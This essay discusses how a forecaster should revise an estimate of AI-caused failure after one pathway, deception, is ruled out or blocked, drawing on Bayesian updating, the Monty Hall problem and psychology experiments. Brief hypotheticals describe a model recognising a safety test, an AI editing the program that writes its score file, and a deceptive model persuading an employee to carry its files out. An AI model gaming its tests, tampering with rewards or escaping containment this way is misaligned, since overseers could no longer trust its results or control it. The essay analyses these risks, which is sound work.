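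Another difficulty arises when someone later discredits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, in which a person looks at a jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. If the person then learns that the lighting is deceptive, that confidence should drop. The same news would not have changed their confidence before they looked. Weisberg shows that Jeffrey's rule, applied only to the claim that the bean is red, can't produce both results.

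The same thing could happen with A if a forecaster lowers its probability from 8% to 2% after a test and then learns that the model recognised the test. Before the test, learning that this model recognises tests might not have changed the probability of A, but now it should undo most of the revision. To calculate how much, the forecaster needs a record of the original 8% and the assumed detection probability, d, as well as the revised 2%. They can then redo the calculation with a lower d. If d is zero, the overall estimate returns to 20%.

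Uncertain evidence from someone else can also be interpreted in two ways. Suppose a team reports that it is "98% sure" that A is absent. Jacobs's *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* compares Jeffrey's rule with a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and explains that they give different results because Jeffrey's rule corrects a belief while Pearl's method improves it. Under Jeffrey's rule, the forecaster takes the team's 2% as the new probability of A, which makes the overall estimate 14.8%. Under Pearl's method, the forecaster treats the report as evidence that is 49 times as probable without A as with it, and combines it with the original 8%. The probability of A then falls to about 0.2% and the overall estimate to 13.2%. The choice of method depends on whether the team's 98% already includes a view of how likely A was to begin with, which the forecaster can ask the team.

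### Results that a team chose to publish

Now suppose a team has perfect tests for both A and the misuse pathway, B, and always publishes exactly one clean result. If both tests come out clean, it picks one at random. The running example counts each failure under a single pathway, so A and B never both occur and at least one test always comes out clean.

The team publishes a clean result for A. This rules out the 8 futures with A, but the other 92 no longer count equally. In the 5 futures with misuse, the team had to publish the result for A because the result for B wasn't clean. In the remaining 87, it could have published either result and would have chosen A in half of them, or 43.5. The forecaster would therefore be reading this report in 48.5 futures, including 5 with failures through misuse and 3.5 with failures through accidents and unlisted causes. The new estimate is 8.5/48.5, or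 17.5%.

The total falls by 2.5 points instead of 7, even though the published result is true and the test was perfect. Most of the difference comes from the misuse estimate, which rises from 5% to 10.3%. The team's silence about B is evidence that something may be wrong there.

This is the Monty Hall problem in another form. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. The contestant's door still has its original one-in-three chance, since the host was never going to open it, and the other closed door has gained all the probability that the opened door lost. The host could have opened that other door and didn't, most likely because the car is behind it. Many people mistakenly think that the two closed doors are now equally likely to hide the car.

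The match is exact if A and B start out equally likely. If each starts at 6.5% and everything else is unchanged, a published clean result for A raises misuse to 13% and leaves the overall estimate at 20%. The forecaster who refuses to change the overall estimate is right in this case, because the team was certain to publish one clean result, and which one it published carries no information about whether something will go wrong. In the running example, A is more likely than B, so a clean result for A is slightly better news than a clean result for B would have been, and the estimate falls a little.

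Only one person solved both of the original problems set by Falk and colleagues. This student, who was outside the main sample, imagined the missing 20% as two extra places where the letter might be and then counted the places left. Falk and colleagues warn that the same method fails for the Monty Hall problem, because the remaining possibilities aren't equally likely after the host has acted.

The right revision depends on how often the team publishes the result for A when both results are clean. If that probability is r, the new estimate is (5 + 7r)/(5 + 87r). If the team always publishes A in that case, r = 1, and the forecaster can use the exclusion rule, which gives 13.0%. If it publishes A only one time in ten, the estimate is 41.6%, because publishing A is then strong evidence that B wasn't clean. If the team publishes both results whatever they are, and both are clean, the estimate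 is 8.0%.

A forecaster usually doesn't know r. It helps to find out which tests the team ran, or better, which tests it promised in advance to report. If the team promised to report on A whatever the result, its silence about B no longer affects what the result for A means.

### Findings that bear on several pathways

Selective publication made the forecaster's evidence twice as likely in the futures with misuse as in the other remaining futures. This imbalance can also arise without selective publication, because different pathways often share causes.

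Suppose researchers rule out A after finding that the developer tightly controls its training process and its models. Tight control also makes a model harder to steal or misuse, so the finding would be less likely in a future where misuse causes a serious failure. If it is half as likely there as in the other remaining futures, the forecaster should count only 2.5 of the 5 futures with misuse. Adding 4 for accidents and 3 for unlisted pathways gives 9.5 failures out of 89.5 futures, or 10.6%. That is lower than the 13.0% from the exclusion rule and also lower than the result of plain subtraction.

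The connection can also run the other way. Researchers might exclude A because they find the model does exactly what its users ask. That is reassuring about hidden aims in the model but not about users who intend harm. If the finding is twice as likely in a future with misuse, the estimate is 17.5%, as with the selective team. If it is 2.6 times as likely, the estimate stays at 20%.

In all of these cases, the forecaster multiplies each outcome's earlier probability by the relative likelihood of the finding if that outcome were going to happen, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

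| Finding | Likelihood under A | Under B | Under C, unlisted and no failure | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, reported whatever the result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 13.0% |
| Test that catches A 80% of the time | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 14.5% |
| One clean result chosen from two | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 17.5% |
| Finding that also counts against misuse | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10.6% |
| Imperfect test that also counts against misuse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 12.2% |

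The likelihoods are judgments, and forecasters who disagree about them can reasonably revise the same estimate by different amounts. To defend a small revision, a forecaster has to say which other pathway the finding makes more likely and roughly by how much. Pointing out that the pathways are connected isn't enough, because many shared causes lower the estimate further. Whatever makes a developer good at preventing one kind of failure, for example, often makes it better at preventing others.

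### Blocking a pathway

So far the forecaster has learned something about whether A will happen. A safeguard that prevents A is different, although people may say they have "ruled out" deception in either case.

Learning that A is absent removes futures from the count, whereas a safeguard leaves all 100 in place and changes how some of them end. Before the safeguard, 8 of them were going to fail through A. If the safeguard works perfectly and all 8 now end well, 12 of the 100 futures still fail, so the estimate is 12%. That estimate would be wrong if the forecaster had only learned that A was absent.

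But the 8 rescued futures aren't necessarily safe. The example counts each failure only under its first cause, and in some of those futures misuse or an accident would have caused a failure later. If the other dangers are as common there as everywhere else, they cause failure in 13.0% of the 8 futures, which adds back about one failure. The total risk is then 13.0%, the same as after learning that A is absent.

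If s is the share of A's probability that ends in failure anyway, then for a perfect safeguard:

new overall estimate = T − a(1 − s)

| Share of A's probability that ends in failure anyway | Overall estimate after blocking A |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| 13% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 14.0% |
| 50% | 16.0% |
| All | 20.0% |

A safeguard that works only part of the time lowers the estimate proportionally less. If it stops 90% of the failures through A, and a quarter of the stopped failures become failures of another kind, the estimate falls from 20% to 14.6%.

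The choice of s matters a great deal for pessimists. For a forecaster with an overall estimate of 90%, blocking an 8% pathway, A, would lower the estimate to 82% if every rescued future were safe. But this forecaster expects other dangers to cause a failure in about 89% of the futures without A, so most of the rescued futures would probably fail anyway and the estimate should hardly change.

### Substitution

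The share s can be higher than the ordinary level of other dangers if blocking A makes another pathway more likely. This is substitution, which terrorism researchers have worried about for decades. Unlike a storm, an attacker can respond to a defence by switching to another method. An analyst who adds up the risks of different kinds of attack and then deletes the one that a new defence prevents will therefore overstate the benefit. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that aircraft hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased.

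Writers on AI safety make a similar argument about AI systems that pursue a goal. Yudkowsky calls the problem "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose an AI is trying to get a high score and its designers forbid it to edit the file that holds the score. The AI still has the same goal, and its next-best plan may be to edit the program that writes the file, which is almost the same plan but breaks no rule. A more capable AI can find more such plans, so each separate ban achieves less.

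In the running example, much of this would happen inside pathway A. If engineers cut a deceptive model off from the internet and it persuades an employee to carry its files out, the failure still belongs to A, because a deceptive model is still acting against its developer. The engineers have blocked only one method, so forecasters should not have set the probability of A to zero. Before using any of these formulas, a forecaster should check that the safeguard covers everything counted under A.

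Substitution between pathways is more likely to come from people changing their behavior. A developer that no longer fears deception might give its models more power and check their work less, making accidents more common. Or a group that meant to do harm by one route could switch to another. If a quarter of A's probability moves to other pathways in this way and the rest moves to safe outcomes, the overall estimate is 14%. If all of it moves to other pathways, the estimate stays at 20%.

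Evidence from crime prevention is against complete substitution as a general rule. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found signs that crime had moved elsewhere in 26% of the cases they examined. In 27%, they found that crime also fell in places or forms that the measure hadn't targeted. One reason for partial substitution is that an attacker's first choice is usually the easiest or most promising. The second choice is harder or fails more often, so some people give up.

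How far this carries over to AI depends on how much worse an AI system's second choice is than its first, which studies of burglars and hijackers can't show. A burglar has limited time and few skills, and the next house may be better protected. The argument about unblocked strategies assumes a system that can search so many plans that it will nearly always find one almost as good as the blocked plan. If that is right, s could be close to 100% for a narrow ban on a very capable system. It would be much lower for a weaker system, or for a safeguard such as cutting off the computing power that every plan needs.

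Substitution also requires an agent that is still pursuing its aims. It can justify a small revision after engineers block a deceptive model, because the model still exists and may pursue its aims another way. The argument doesn't apply when a forecaster learns that no deceptive model exists.

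## Keeping the overall estimate fixed: the experiments and the case for it

Complete substitution is a good reason to keep the overall estimate at 20% after excluding pathway A. But Zhao and Osherson found in two experiments that when one member of a category is ruled out, people keep the category's total probability fixed and give the lost probability to the other members, even when nothing has replaced the lost member. They named this category-based updating. It isn't obviously a mistake, since at least one theory of evidence permits it, and a forecaster could cite that theory to defend an unchanged estimate.

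### Miss Marple's suspects

In the full version of the murder case with eight suspects, the detective is Agatha Christie's Miss Marple. She saw the crime from afar and had the impression that the culprit was a man, so she gives the four men 70% between them and the four women 30%. David's alibi then rules him out, which removes 18 percentage points from the men's total. Miss Marple is "still convinced that the guilty party is a man", so she keeps the men's total at 70%.

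To do this, she multiplies the probabilities of the other three men by 70/52 and leaves the women's alone. Proportional updating rescales all seven.

| Suspect | Before the alibi | Category-based updating | Proportional updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert | 17% | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| Bruce | 18% | 24.2% | 22.0% |
| Charles | 17% | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| David | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| **All men** | **70%** | **70%** | **63.4%** |
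| **All women** | **30%** | **30%** | **36.6%** |

The gap between the two methods widens with each additional alibi. If Bruce and Charles are innocent too, category-based updating gives Albert the full 70%, while proportional updating gives him 36.2%. Zhao and Osherson do not settle whether people would give Albert 70% or would at some point stop believing the culprit was a man.

Miss Marple could also keep the men's total at 70% by dividing David's points equally among the other three, which resembles what the philosopher David Lewis called "imaging". The results (23%, 24% and 23%) are almost the same as with proportional shares because the men started out about equally likely. But if she had given Charles only 0.1%, an equal share would raise him to 6.1% for no good reason. Zhao and Osherson credit this kind of objection to the philosopher Kotzen and use proportional shares.

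Miss Marple's answer would be right if the police had promised to name one innocent man, chosen at random, whoever the culprit was. If one of the other men is guilty, three men are innocent, and David had a one-in-three chance of being named. If a woman is guilty, all four men are innocent, and his chance was one in four. Hearing David named would then make it a little more likely that one of the other men did it, and the men's total should stay at 69.8%. The same effect appears in the case of the safety team that always publishes one clean result. In the story, though, David turns out to have an alibi, and the men's total should fall.

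### Shapes on a screen

The first experiment tested 41 Princeton undergraduates on eight objects, which differed in shape (triangle or pentagon), colour (blue or green) and line (solid or dotted). On each of eight trials, a computer showed 100 random draws from these objects for a tenth of a second each, too fast to count. It then made one more draw out of sight. The students estimated the probability that each object was the hidden one. Next, the computer ruled out one object, and the students estimated the probabilities of the other seven again. They could not continue until their numbers added up to 100%.

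In one trial, each of the four blue objects had a 20% chance of being drawn and each of the green ones had a 5% chance. A student who estimated exactly these figures should have lowered the total for blue from 80% to 75% after one blue object was excluded. Category-based updating would have left it at 80%.

Zhao and Osherson analysed only the 255 of 328 trials in which a student had given every member of one such group a higher probability than every member of the other, and had given none a probability of zero. For each trial, they used both rules to predict the student's second estimates from the first, then checked which prediction was closer to the actual ones.

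When the excluded object came from the more probable category, the students were closer to category-based updating in 91 of 131 trials, and they kept the category's total exactly the same in 57 of the 131 (43%). When it came from the less probable category, they were closer to proportional updating in 78 of 124 trials, and they kept the total the same in 27% of the 124.

The result for the more probable category is fairly solid. Of the 41 students, 29 were closer to category-based updating in most of their trials and 7 were closer to proportional updating. The difference in average error was statistically significant (p = 0.01). For the less probable category, the difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

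### Prices, cities and countries

The second experiment used general knowledge questions instead of shapes. Thirty Princeton undergraduates saw eight familiar items at a time and estimated the probability that each one ranked highest on some measure. For example, the items were four headphones and four GPS devices, ranked by price on Amazon, or four Asian and four European countries, ranked by GDP. The students then learned that one item did not rank highest, and estimated again.

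The students showed the same pattern. They were closer to category-based updating in 64 of the 90 trials where the excluded item came from the more probable category, and closer to proportional updating in 42 of the 60 where it came from the less probable one. Only 150 of the 300 trials could be used, because in the rest the students' first estimates did not divide neatly into a more probable and a less probable group.

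| Experiment | Excluded item came from | Closer rule | Error of category-based rule | Error of proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | More probable category | Category-based, 91 of 131 | 0.165 | 0.181 |
| Shapes | Less probable category | Proportional, 78 of 124 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| General knowledge | More probable category | Category-based, 64 of 90 | 0.135 | 0.168 |
| General knowledge | Less probable category | Proportional, 42 of 60 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

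The error measures how far the students' eight numbers were from a rule's predictions. Zhao and Osherson describe it as an average over the eight numbers, but figures this large look more like sums. In the trial that gave each blue object 20%, the two rules' predictions differ by only 0.10 in total. So the students' answers were typically further from both rules than the rules are from each other, at least when the excluded object came from the more probable category. Zhao and Osherson conclude that people probably compromised between the two rules.

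The phrase "closer to proportional updating" may overstate how proportional the students' revisions were. Proportional updating changes all seven remaining numbers, but when the excluded shape came from the less probable category, students changed only about a quarter of them on average. They seem to have added the few freed percentage points to just one or two objects. Rounding could explain some of this, since a student who answers in whole numbers can't record a rise from 5% to 5.3%.

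The students may also have wondered how the computer chose which object to name. If they assumed that it would always name a blue object that hadn't come up, they were right to keep the total for blue fixed, just as Miss Marple would be after the police announcement. But the same assumption about green objects would have led them to keep the total for green fixed, which they did much less often.

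A search by title found no published replication of either experiment, although a wider search might find one. The evidence for category-based updating therefore comes from 71 students at one university.

### The distance from headphones to AI risk

The experiments don't straightforwardly predict that AI forecasters will revise too little. The effect appeared only when the excluded item belonged to the more probable category, and a forecaster who puts the risk of failure at 20% considers failure the less probable outcome, as did most of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. Taken literally, the results suggest that such forecasters would come closer to the proportional rule.

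For a forecaster like Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of failure at 99%, failure is the more probable category, but ruling out a pathway should hardly change an estimate that high anyway. The effect would distort estimates more in the middle of the range. If a forecaster shares the 2026 expert panel's estimate of 62% for a major AI-driven disaster, ruling out a pathway with a probability of 8% should lower the estimate to 58.7%, and the experiments give some reason to expect a smaller change.

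Another difference is that the students had two groups of four similar items, while a forecaster has a list of failure pathways and a single alternative, "no failure". This might make under-revision worse, because misuse and accidents resemble deception more than "no failure" does, so forecasters may move deception's points to them. Or it might reduce under-revision, because anyone who thinks mainly in terms of failure and no failure will see ruling out a pathway as good news. Neither experiment included this arrangement.

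A better match is a question that assumes the failure has happened, like the 2020 poll in which researchers were asked to divide 100% among possible causes of a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher puts 70% on several kinds of misaligned AI and the rest on misuse and war, then learns that one of the misaligned kinds was not the cause. Based on the experiments, the researcher is likely to keep the share for misaligned AI close to 70% when it should fall. The shares would still correctly add up to 100%, but the researcher would be overrating misaligned AI when deciding what to work on.

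The students also never stated a total. They gave eight separate numbers, which Zhao and Osherson added up, whereas many AI forecasters publish a total and never write down the parts. Forecasters may find it harder to change a number they have defended in public than a sum they never calculated, but we can't tell from these experiments.

The computer also forced the students' estimates to add up to 100%, so they had to put the spare probability somewhere. In earlier experiments with murder mysteries, people without such a check often gave estimates that didn't add up. A forecaster with pen and paper could cross out pathway A, leave the other pathways' estimates unchanged and keep the overall estimate at 20%. The remaining pathways would then add up to only 12%, and the forecaster wouldn't have judged any of them more likely, but the unchanged total would make this look like category-based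 updating.

Zhao and Osherson also did not ask the students in advance what they would think if a particular item were excluded. They inferred it from the students' first estimates. Miss Marple's first estimates imply that Albert's probability, supposing David is innocent, is 20.7%, but nobody knows whether a real Miss Marple would have said 20.7% or 22.9% if asked beforehand. If she would have said 22.9%, her estimates were inconsistent before she learned of the alibi, and her revision didn't cause the inconsistency.

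These experiments make it plausible that some forecasters keep their overall estimate fixed when they shouldn't, but they provide little evidence of how many do so or how large the resulting errors are.

### Credence that flows down

Zhao and Osherson explain their results with a distinction from an unpublished 2012 paper by Kotzen. Credence, or degree of belief, "flows up" when a person believes in a category because of what they believe about its members, and "flows down" in the reverse case. A student who has just watched a stream of mostly blue objects has a direct impression of blueness and uses it to judge the probability of a blue solid triangle. GPS devices likewise seem expensive in general, so any particular one seems likely to be expensive. A category that seems improbable gives no such support to its members, which may be why the effect disappeared for less probable categories.

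This resembles the difference between direct and built estimates of AI risk. Someone might put the risk at 20% because people have never had to control anything more capable than themselves, a reason that isn't specific to deception, misuse or accidents. If they later divide the 20% among pathways, their estimate for each pathway is derived from the overall estimate.

The case for leaving the estimate alone would then go like this:

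1. The 20% rests on a general argument that AI is dangerous.
2. The 8% for deception is only a guess about what form the danger will take.
3. Ruling out deception removes the guess and leaves the general argument as strong as before.
4. So the overall estimate should stay at 20%.

The first two premises are often true, since many people estimate the total directly. The third is weak because a general argument can lose support when one of the outcomes it made likely doesn't happen.

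Suppose the forecaster gives the general argument a 25% chance of being sound, with an 80% chance of failure if it is sound and none otherwise. The overall chance of failure is then 20%, and deception accounts for 8 points of it, as usual. The argument is sound in 25 of the 100 futures. Excluding deception removes 8 of those 25 and none of the other 75, so the argument is sound in 17 of the remaining 92, or 18.5%. Failure occurs in 12 of those 17, so the chance of failure if the argument is sound falls from 80% to 70.6%. Multiplying 18.5% by 70.6% gives 13.0%, the same result as building the estimate from separate pathways.

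The direction in which credence flowed explains where the 8% came from, but it doesn't exempt the forecaster from the exclusion rule.

There is also a simpler reason why the pathways constrain the total. Deception counts as a pathway only if it leads to failure, so the overall estimate can't be lower than the probability of deception. If new evidence raised that probability from 8% to 30%, even a forecaster whose estimate came entirely from a general argument would need an overall estimate of at least 30%. Evidence about a single pathway can therefore raise the total, and it would be strange if evidence about the same pathway could never lower it.

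### Belief functions

A defender of the fixed estimate can reply that ordinary probability is at fault, because it makes people divide their belief among outcomes even when their evidence doesn't support a division. The statistician Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* launched an alternative, the theory of belief functions (Shafer 2016, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*). Zhao and Osherson think this theory may describe their students better than standard probabilities do.

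Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, sets out one version. Evidence gives each set of outcomes a "mass", written m, and the masses add up to 1. A mass can belong to a whole set without being divided among its members. The degree of belief in X adds up every mass that lies entirely inside X, and the plausibility of X adds up every mass that at least overlaps with it:

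bel(X) = sum of m(B) over every non-empty set B that lies inside X

pl(X) = sum of m(B) over every set B that overlaps with X

If all the mass is on single outcomes, the two are equal and the theory reduces to ordinary probability.

Smets also uses a murder as an example. A witness who is 70% reliable says that the killer is a man. This evidence puts a mass of 0.7 on the set of men and the other 0.3 on the set of all suspects, because an unreliable witness tells us nothing. Belief that the killer is a man is then 0.7, and belief that the killer is a woman is 0. Under ordinary probability, if men and women were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the killer is a man is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

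Suppose there are only two male suspects, Phil and Tom, and Phil turns out to be innocent. When new information rules out some members of a set, the set's mass passes to the remaining members. All 0.7 therefore goes to Tom, and belief that the killer is a man doesn't change. This rule formalizes Miss Marple's reasoning. The witness reported only the killer's sex, and Phil's alibi seems unrelated to the witness.

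To a Bayesian, Phil's innocence is evidence against the witness's reliability. If the witness is reliable, the killer is one of two men, and Phil had a 50% chance of being guilty (assuming the two were equally likely). If the witness is unreliable, his chance was 25%. Phil was therefore less likely to be innocent if the witness is reliable, so learning that he is innocent lowers the probability that the witness is reliable from 70% to 60.9%. The probability that the killer is a man falls from 85% to 73.9%. The general argument for AI risk lost support in the same way.

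*Belief in Belief Functions* (Laskey, 2013) traces the dispute to what each side does when part of a problem has no probabilities. In its example, a spy tries to find out whether an enemy will attack at dawn. The spy may learn that it will, that it won't, or nothing. She reports in one of two codes, chosen at random, with the second twice as likely as the first. Her message is "BANANA", which means "no attack" in the second code and "I couldn't find out" in the first. Belief function theory gives a belief of 2/3 that there will be no attack and leaves 1/3 uncommitted.

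Laskey then changes the first code so that "BANANA" can mean either "I couldn't find out" or "no attack". The belief stays at 2/3, because a message in the first code still doesn't settle whether the enemy will attack. But for a Bayesian, the message now triples the odds that the spy saw there would be no attack rather than learned nothing, whereas the original message only doubled them. No Bayesian could give the same answer in both cases, whatever they believed beforehand. A follower of Shafer replies that nobody said how likely the spy was to learn anything, so there is no reason to accept what such a probability would imply.

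*A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013) finds a similar problem in a puzzle about three prisoners, one of whom will be pardoned. The jailer tells prisoner a that b will not be pardoned. If a is to be pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and nobody knows how he would choose. Depending on that choice, the probability that a will be pardoned could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The usual rule for updating belief functions gives exactly 1/2, a result the paper calls "much more mysterious". A forecaster who used that rule on a selectively published test result could get a precise number without accounting for the selection.

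Smets separates beliefs from bets and holds that people should convert their belief functions into ordinary probabilities before making a decision. The usual conversion divides each mass equally among the outcomes it covers. If there is one female suspect besides Phil and Tom, the betting probability that the killer is a man starts at 90%. Phil's alibi lowers it to 85%, although the degree of belief that the killer is a man stays at 0.7. So people may need to act differently even when their degree of belief hasn't changed. In a 1993 paper listed in *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, Smets claims that nobody can build a Dutch book against his model, although it doesn't update by Bayes's rule. Critics dispute this claim.

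The theory still has supporters, partly because it can represent ignorance. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) uses it to assess suspects in criminal cases, and *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (2023) recommends it for radical uncertainty, when people can't list all the possibilities. Nobody has listed all the possibilities for AI risk either. A forecaster could put a mass of 0.2 on failure as a whole and 0.8 on no failure. If deception were then ruled out, the whole 0.2 would move to the other ways of failing as a group, and the overall estimate would stay at 20%.

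But this forecaster no longer has a separate probability for each pathway. The forecaster assigns all of the 0.2 to failure as a whole and none to deception in particular, so belief in a failure through deception is 0 and its plausibility is 0.2. A forecaster who gives deception 8% has already supplied the probabilities that a follower of Shafer says are missing. Belief functions therefore offer a consistent way to hold the total fixed, but only to forecasters who decline to say how likely each pathway is.

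### Learning how failures work

Another of Smets's examples comes closer to a defence that a Bayesian can accept. One circuit in a piece of equipment has broken. The green circuits come from a good factory, and the white and pink ones come from a worse factory, which probably made the broken one. Colour itself does not affect how often a circuit breaks.

Suppose an engineer learns that the worse factory's circuits in this equipment are all white. That shouldn't change the probability that the broken circuit came from the worse factory, and Bayesians agree. Now suppose a sensor shows only that the broken circuit isn't pink. Smets thinks this shouldn't change the probability either, but Bayesians disagree. If the probability for the worse factory started at 70%, divided equally between white and pink, the sensor's report lowers it to 35/65, or 53.8%. Smets objects that nobody picked the broken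 circuit at random. But a Bayesian probability can describe a person's uncertainty without any random choice, and someone who thought there was a 35% chance that the broken circuit was pink has to reassign that 35% to the remaining possibilities.

Findings about AI can differ in the same way. A team might learn that no failure will come from deception, which is like learning that the broken circuit isn't pink. Or it might learn that dangerous deception can't happen, which is more like learning that the factory never used pink paint.

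Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that this kind of deception is feasible. Any failure will come through deception if it is feasible and some other way if it isn't, and the chance of failure is 20% in both cases. Out of 100 possible futures, deception is feasible in 40, and 8 of those end in failure. Of the other 60, 12 end in failure. Learning that deception isn't feasible rules out all 40 futures in which it was, including the 32 in which nothing would have gone wrong. The new estimate is 12/60, which is still 20%.

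This doesn't break the exclusion rule, because the forecaster has learned more than that A won't occur. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 2013) describes a similar contrast for people who are unsure which of several sets of probabilities is right. "Conditioning" revises every set to reflect the news, while "constraining" discards the sets that didn't already treat the news as certain and leaves the others unchanged. Voorbraak associates conditioning mainly with reducing uncertainty about what is true, and constraining with reducing ignorance about the probabilities themselves. In the example, the forecaster discards the picture in which deception is feasible and keeps the other one, which already put failure at 20%.

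The defence now depends on the strong assumption that misuse, accidents and unlisted causes produce failure in 20% of the futures where deception isn't feasible and in none of those where it is. If they cause failure equally often in both groups, the estimate drops to 12%, as in the earlier example of a model that turned out not to be deceptive. To keep the estimate unchanged, a forecaster needs a reason to think that other dangers are greater where deception isn't feasible, and not just that AI is dangerous in general.

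### When the estimate can stay at 20%

Sometimes the possibility of deception never influenced the overall estimate. A forecaster might have assigned it 8% only because someone asked for a breakdown and the numbers had to add up to 20%. If the forecaster now thinks the right figure was much lower, ruling out deception should reduce the overall estimate by correspondingly less.

| Probability that A should have had | Overall estimate after excluding A |
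|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0% |
| 1% | 19.2% |
| 2% | 18.4% |
| 4% | 16.7% |
| 8% | 13.0% |

The forecaster then has to correct the rest of the earlier table too. If A deserved only 1%, the other pathways must have deserved 19%, and the forecaster should be able to say which of them were too low. A forecaster who raised the estimate last year because a model had deceived its testers can't easily claim now that the pathway never mattered, even if a clean test makes that conclusion tempting.

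The estimate can also stay the same if other pathways will cause the failures that A would have caused. Other pathways could completely substitute for A after engineers block it, or deception could be infeasible and other dangers greater as a result. In both cases, the forecaster is making a claim about the other pathways that someone else can check. "There are many ways for AI to go wrong" doesn't justify keeping the estimate fixed, because the table already gives those other ways 12%.

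Finally, other news may have arrived at the same time. For example, AI systems might have improved faster than expected while a team was ruling out deception. To bring the estimate back to 20%, this news has to raise the odds of a failure through the remaining pathways from 12:80 to 20:80. It would have to be about 1.7 times as likely in futures that end in such a failure as in futures without one. Evidence of that modest strength could easily emerge over a year. The forecaster should still record two revisions, one down to 13.0% and one back up to 20%, because later findings may overturn only one of them.

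## Judging pathways one at a time and forgetting the unlisted ones

A forecaster can also stay at 20% through inattention. In category-based updating, the habit Zhao and Osherson reported, people at least move the excluded member's probability somewhere else. But when psychologists gave students murder mysteries in the 1980s, many students changed only their rating of the suspect a clue was about.

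### One clue, one suspect

Robinson and Hastie (1985), in *Revision of Opinion When a Hypothesis Is Eliminated from Consideration*, asked people to rate each suspect's probability of guilt as clues came in. Exactly one suspect was guilty, so evidence that one was innocent was good reason to suspect the others more. People mostly changed their rating only for the suspect the clue was about. Even when a clue cleared a suspect completely, they often left their ratings of the others unchanged.

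These people may not have known that the ratings should add up to 100%, or they may have thought of each suspect as a separate question. To try to find out which, the same two psychologists ran three more experiments, reported in *Tracing the footsteps of Sherlock Holmes* (Van Wallendael and Hastie, 1990), and counted the clues that students asked for. An alibi for one suspect brings students closer to a solution only if they see that it makes the other suspects more likely, so those students should need fewer clues than students who treat the suspects separately.

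| Experiment | Students | What the researchers varied | Correlation (should be −1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Three or four suspects; an alibi at the start for half of the students | −0.06 to −0.42 |
| 2 | 120 | An alibi after 5, 10 or 15 clues | −0.28 and −0.30 |
| 3 | 120 | Share of clues that pointed to several suspects: none, 20% or 40% | −0.14 to −0.45 |

In the first experiment, students read a short story about a murdered banker and rated each suspect from 0 to 100. They then picked clues from a grid of suspects and types of information, such as motives or whereabouts, and rated all the suspects again after each clue. The screen showed all the ratings together and students could change them, so poor memory doesn't explain the results.

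Students changed at least one rating after 189 of the 241 clues. In 35% of those cases, they changed only the rating of the suspect in the clue. In another 13%, they changed two or more suspects' ratings, all in the same direction. Almost half of the revisions were non-complementary, meaning that a change in one suspect's rating was not offset by opposite changes in the others'. The other 52% mixed rises and falls, but rarely in the proportions that Bayes's rule requires. In the second experiment, 47% of 1,581 revisions were non-complementary.

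The correlations compare the change in rating for the suspect the clue was about with the total change for the other suspects. If the ratings always added up to 100, a rise of ten points for one suspect would mean a total fall of ten for the rest, and the correlation would be −1.00. The actual correlations were much weaker in every experiment.

Students did not ask for fewer clues after a suspect was cleared. In the first experiment, those who saw an alibi asked for 2.37 clues about each remaining suspect, and those who didn't asked for 1.99, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, students took 13.2 clues on average after an early alibi and 12.4 after a late one. The third experiment fixed the number of clues at 15 and tested whether clues about several suspects at once would get students to think of them as a group, but found no clear difference.

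Van Wallendael and Hastie conclude that people probably represent the suspects independently. They also considered the theory of belief functions, under which someone could move a cleared suspect's share of belief to the remaining suspects as a group without raising belief in any one of them. But that person should also have needed fewer clues after an alibi, at least a late one.

These results are less direct evidence about exclusions than they appear. The percentages describe ordinary clues, because the researchers left out ratings made after an alibi and referred readers to the 1985 paper. Most of the 1990 evidence on exclusion comes from the clue requests, but students may have noticed that the case had become easier and used the extra clues to be surer of their answer. Van Wallendael and Hastie admit that they can't lightly dismiss this explanation. In the second experiment, 70% of the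 students with an early alibi named the right culprit, compared with 57% with a late alibi and 26% with none.

### Totals above 100%

When people judge each suspect separately, their probabilities can also add up to more than 100%. In the first of the 1990 experiments, students fairly often gave the suspect they accused a 90% chance of being guilty and another suspect 80% or 85%.

Karl Halvor Teigen had found the same thing with other kinds of questions. In a 1983 paper, he suggested that most people don't think of probability as a fixed total to be shared out. In a 1988 study, students judging who would win a contest gave each candidate an average probability of 27.7%, for a total of about 550%. Only 3 of the 31 students gave estimates that added up to 100%. *Additivity neglect in probability estimates* (Riege and Teigen, 2013) reported four experiments in which people were less likely to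 reach 100% when they marked scales than when they wrote their own numbers in a list. People who were good with numbers did better.

The problem mostly disappears when there are only two possibilities. According to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2000), estimates for two events typically add up to about 100%, while those for three or more often add up to far more. There was also a hint of this in the murder mysteries, where the strongest correlation in the first 1990 experiment, −0.42, came from students for whom an alibi had reduced three suspects to two.

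Most forecasters of AI risk will probably keep "failure" at 20% and "no failure" at 80%, because they have only two outcomes to judge. The list of pathways to failure is longer, and the probabilities they give those pathways may not add up to 20%.

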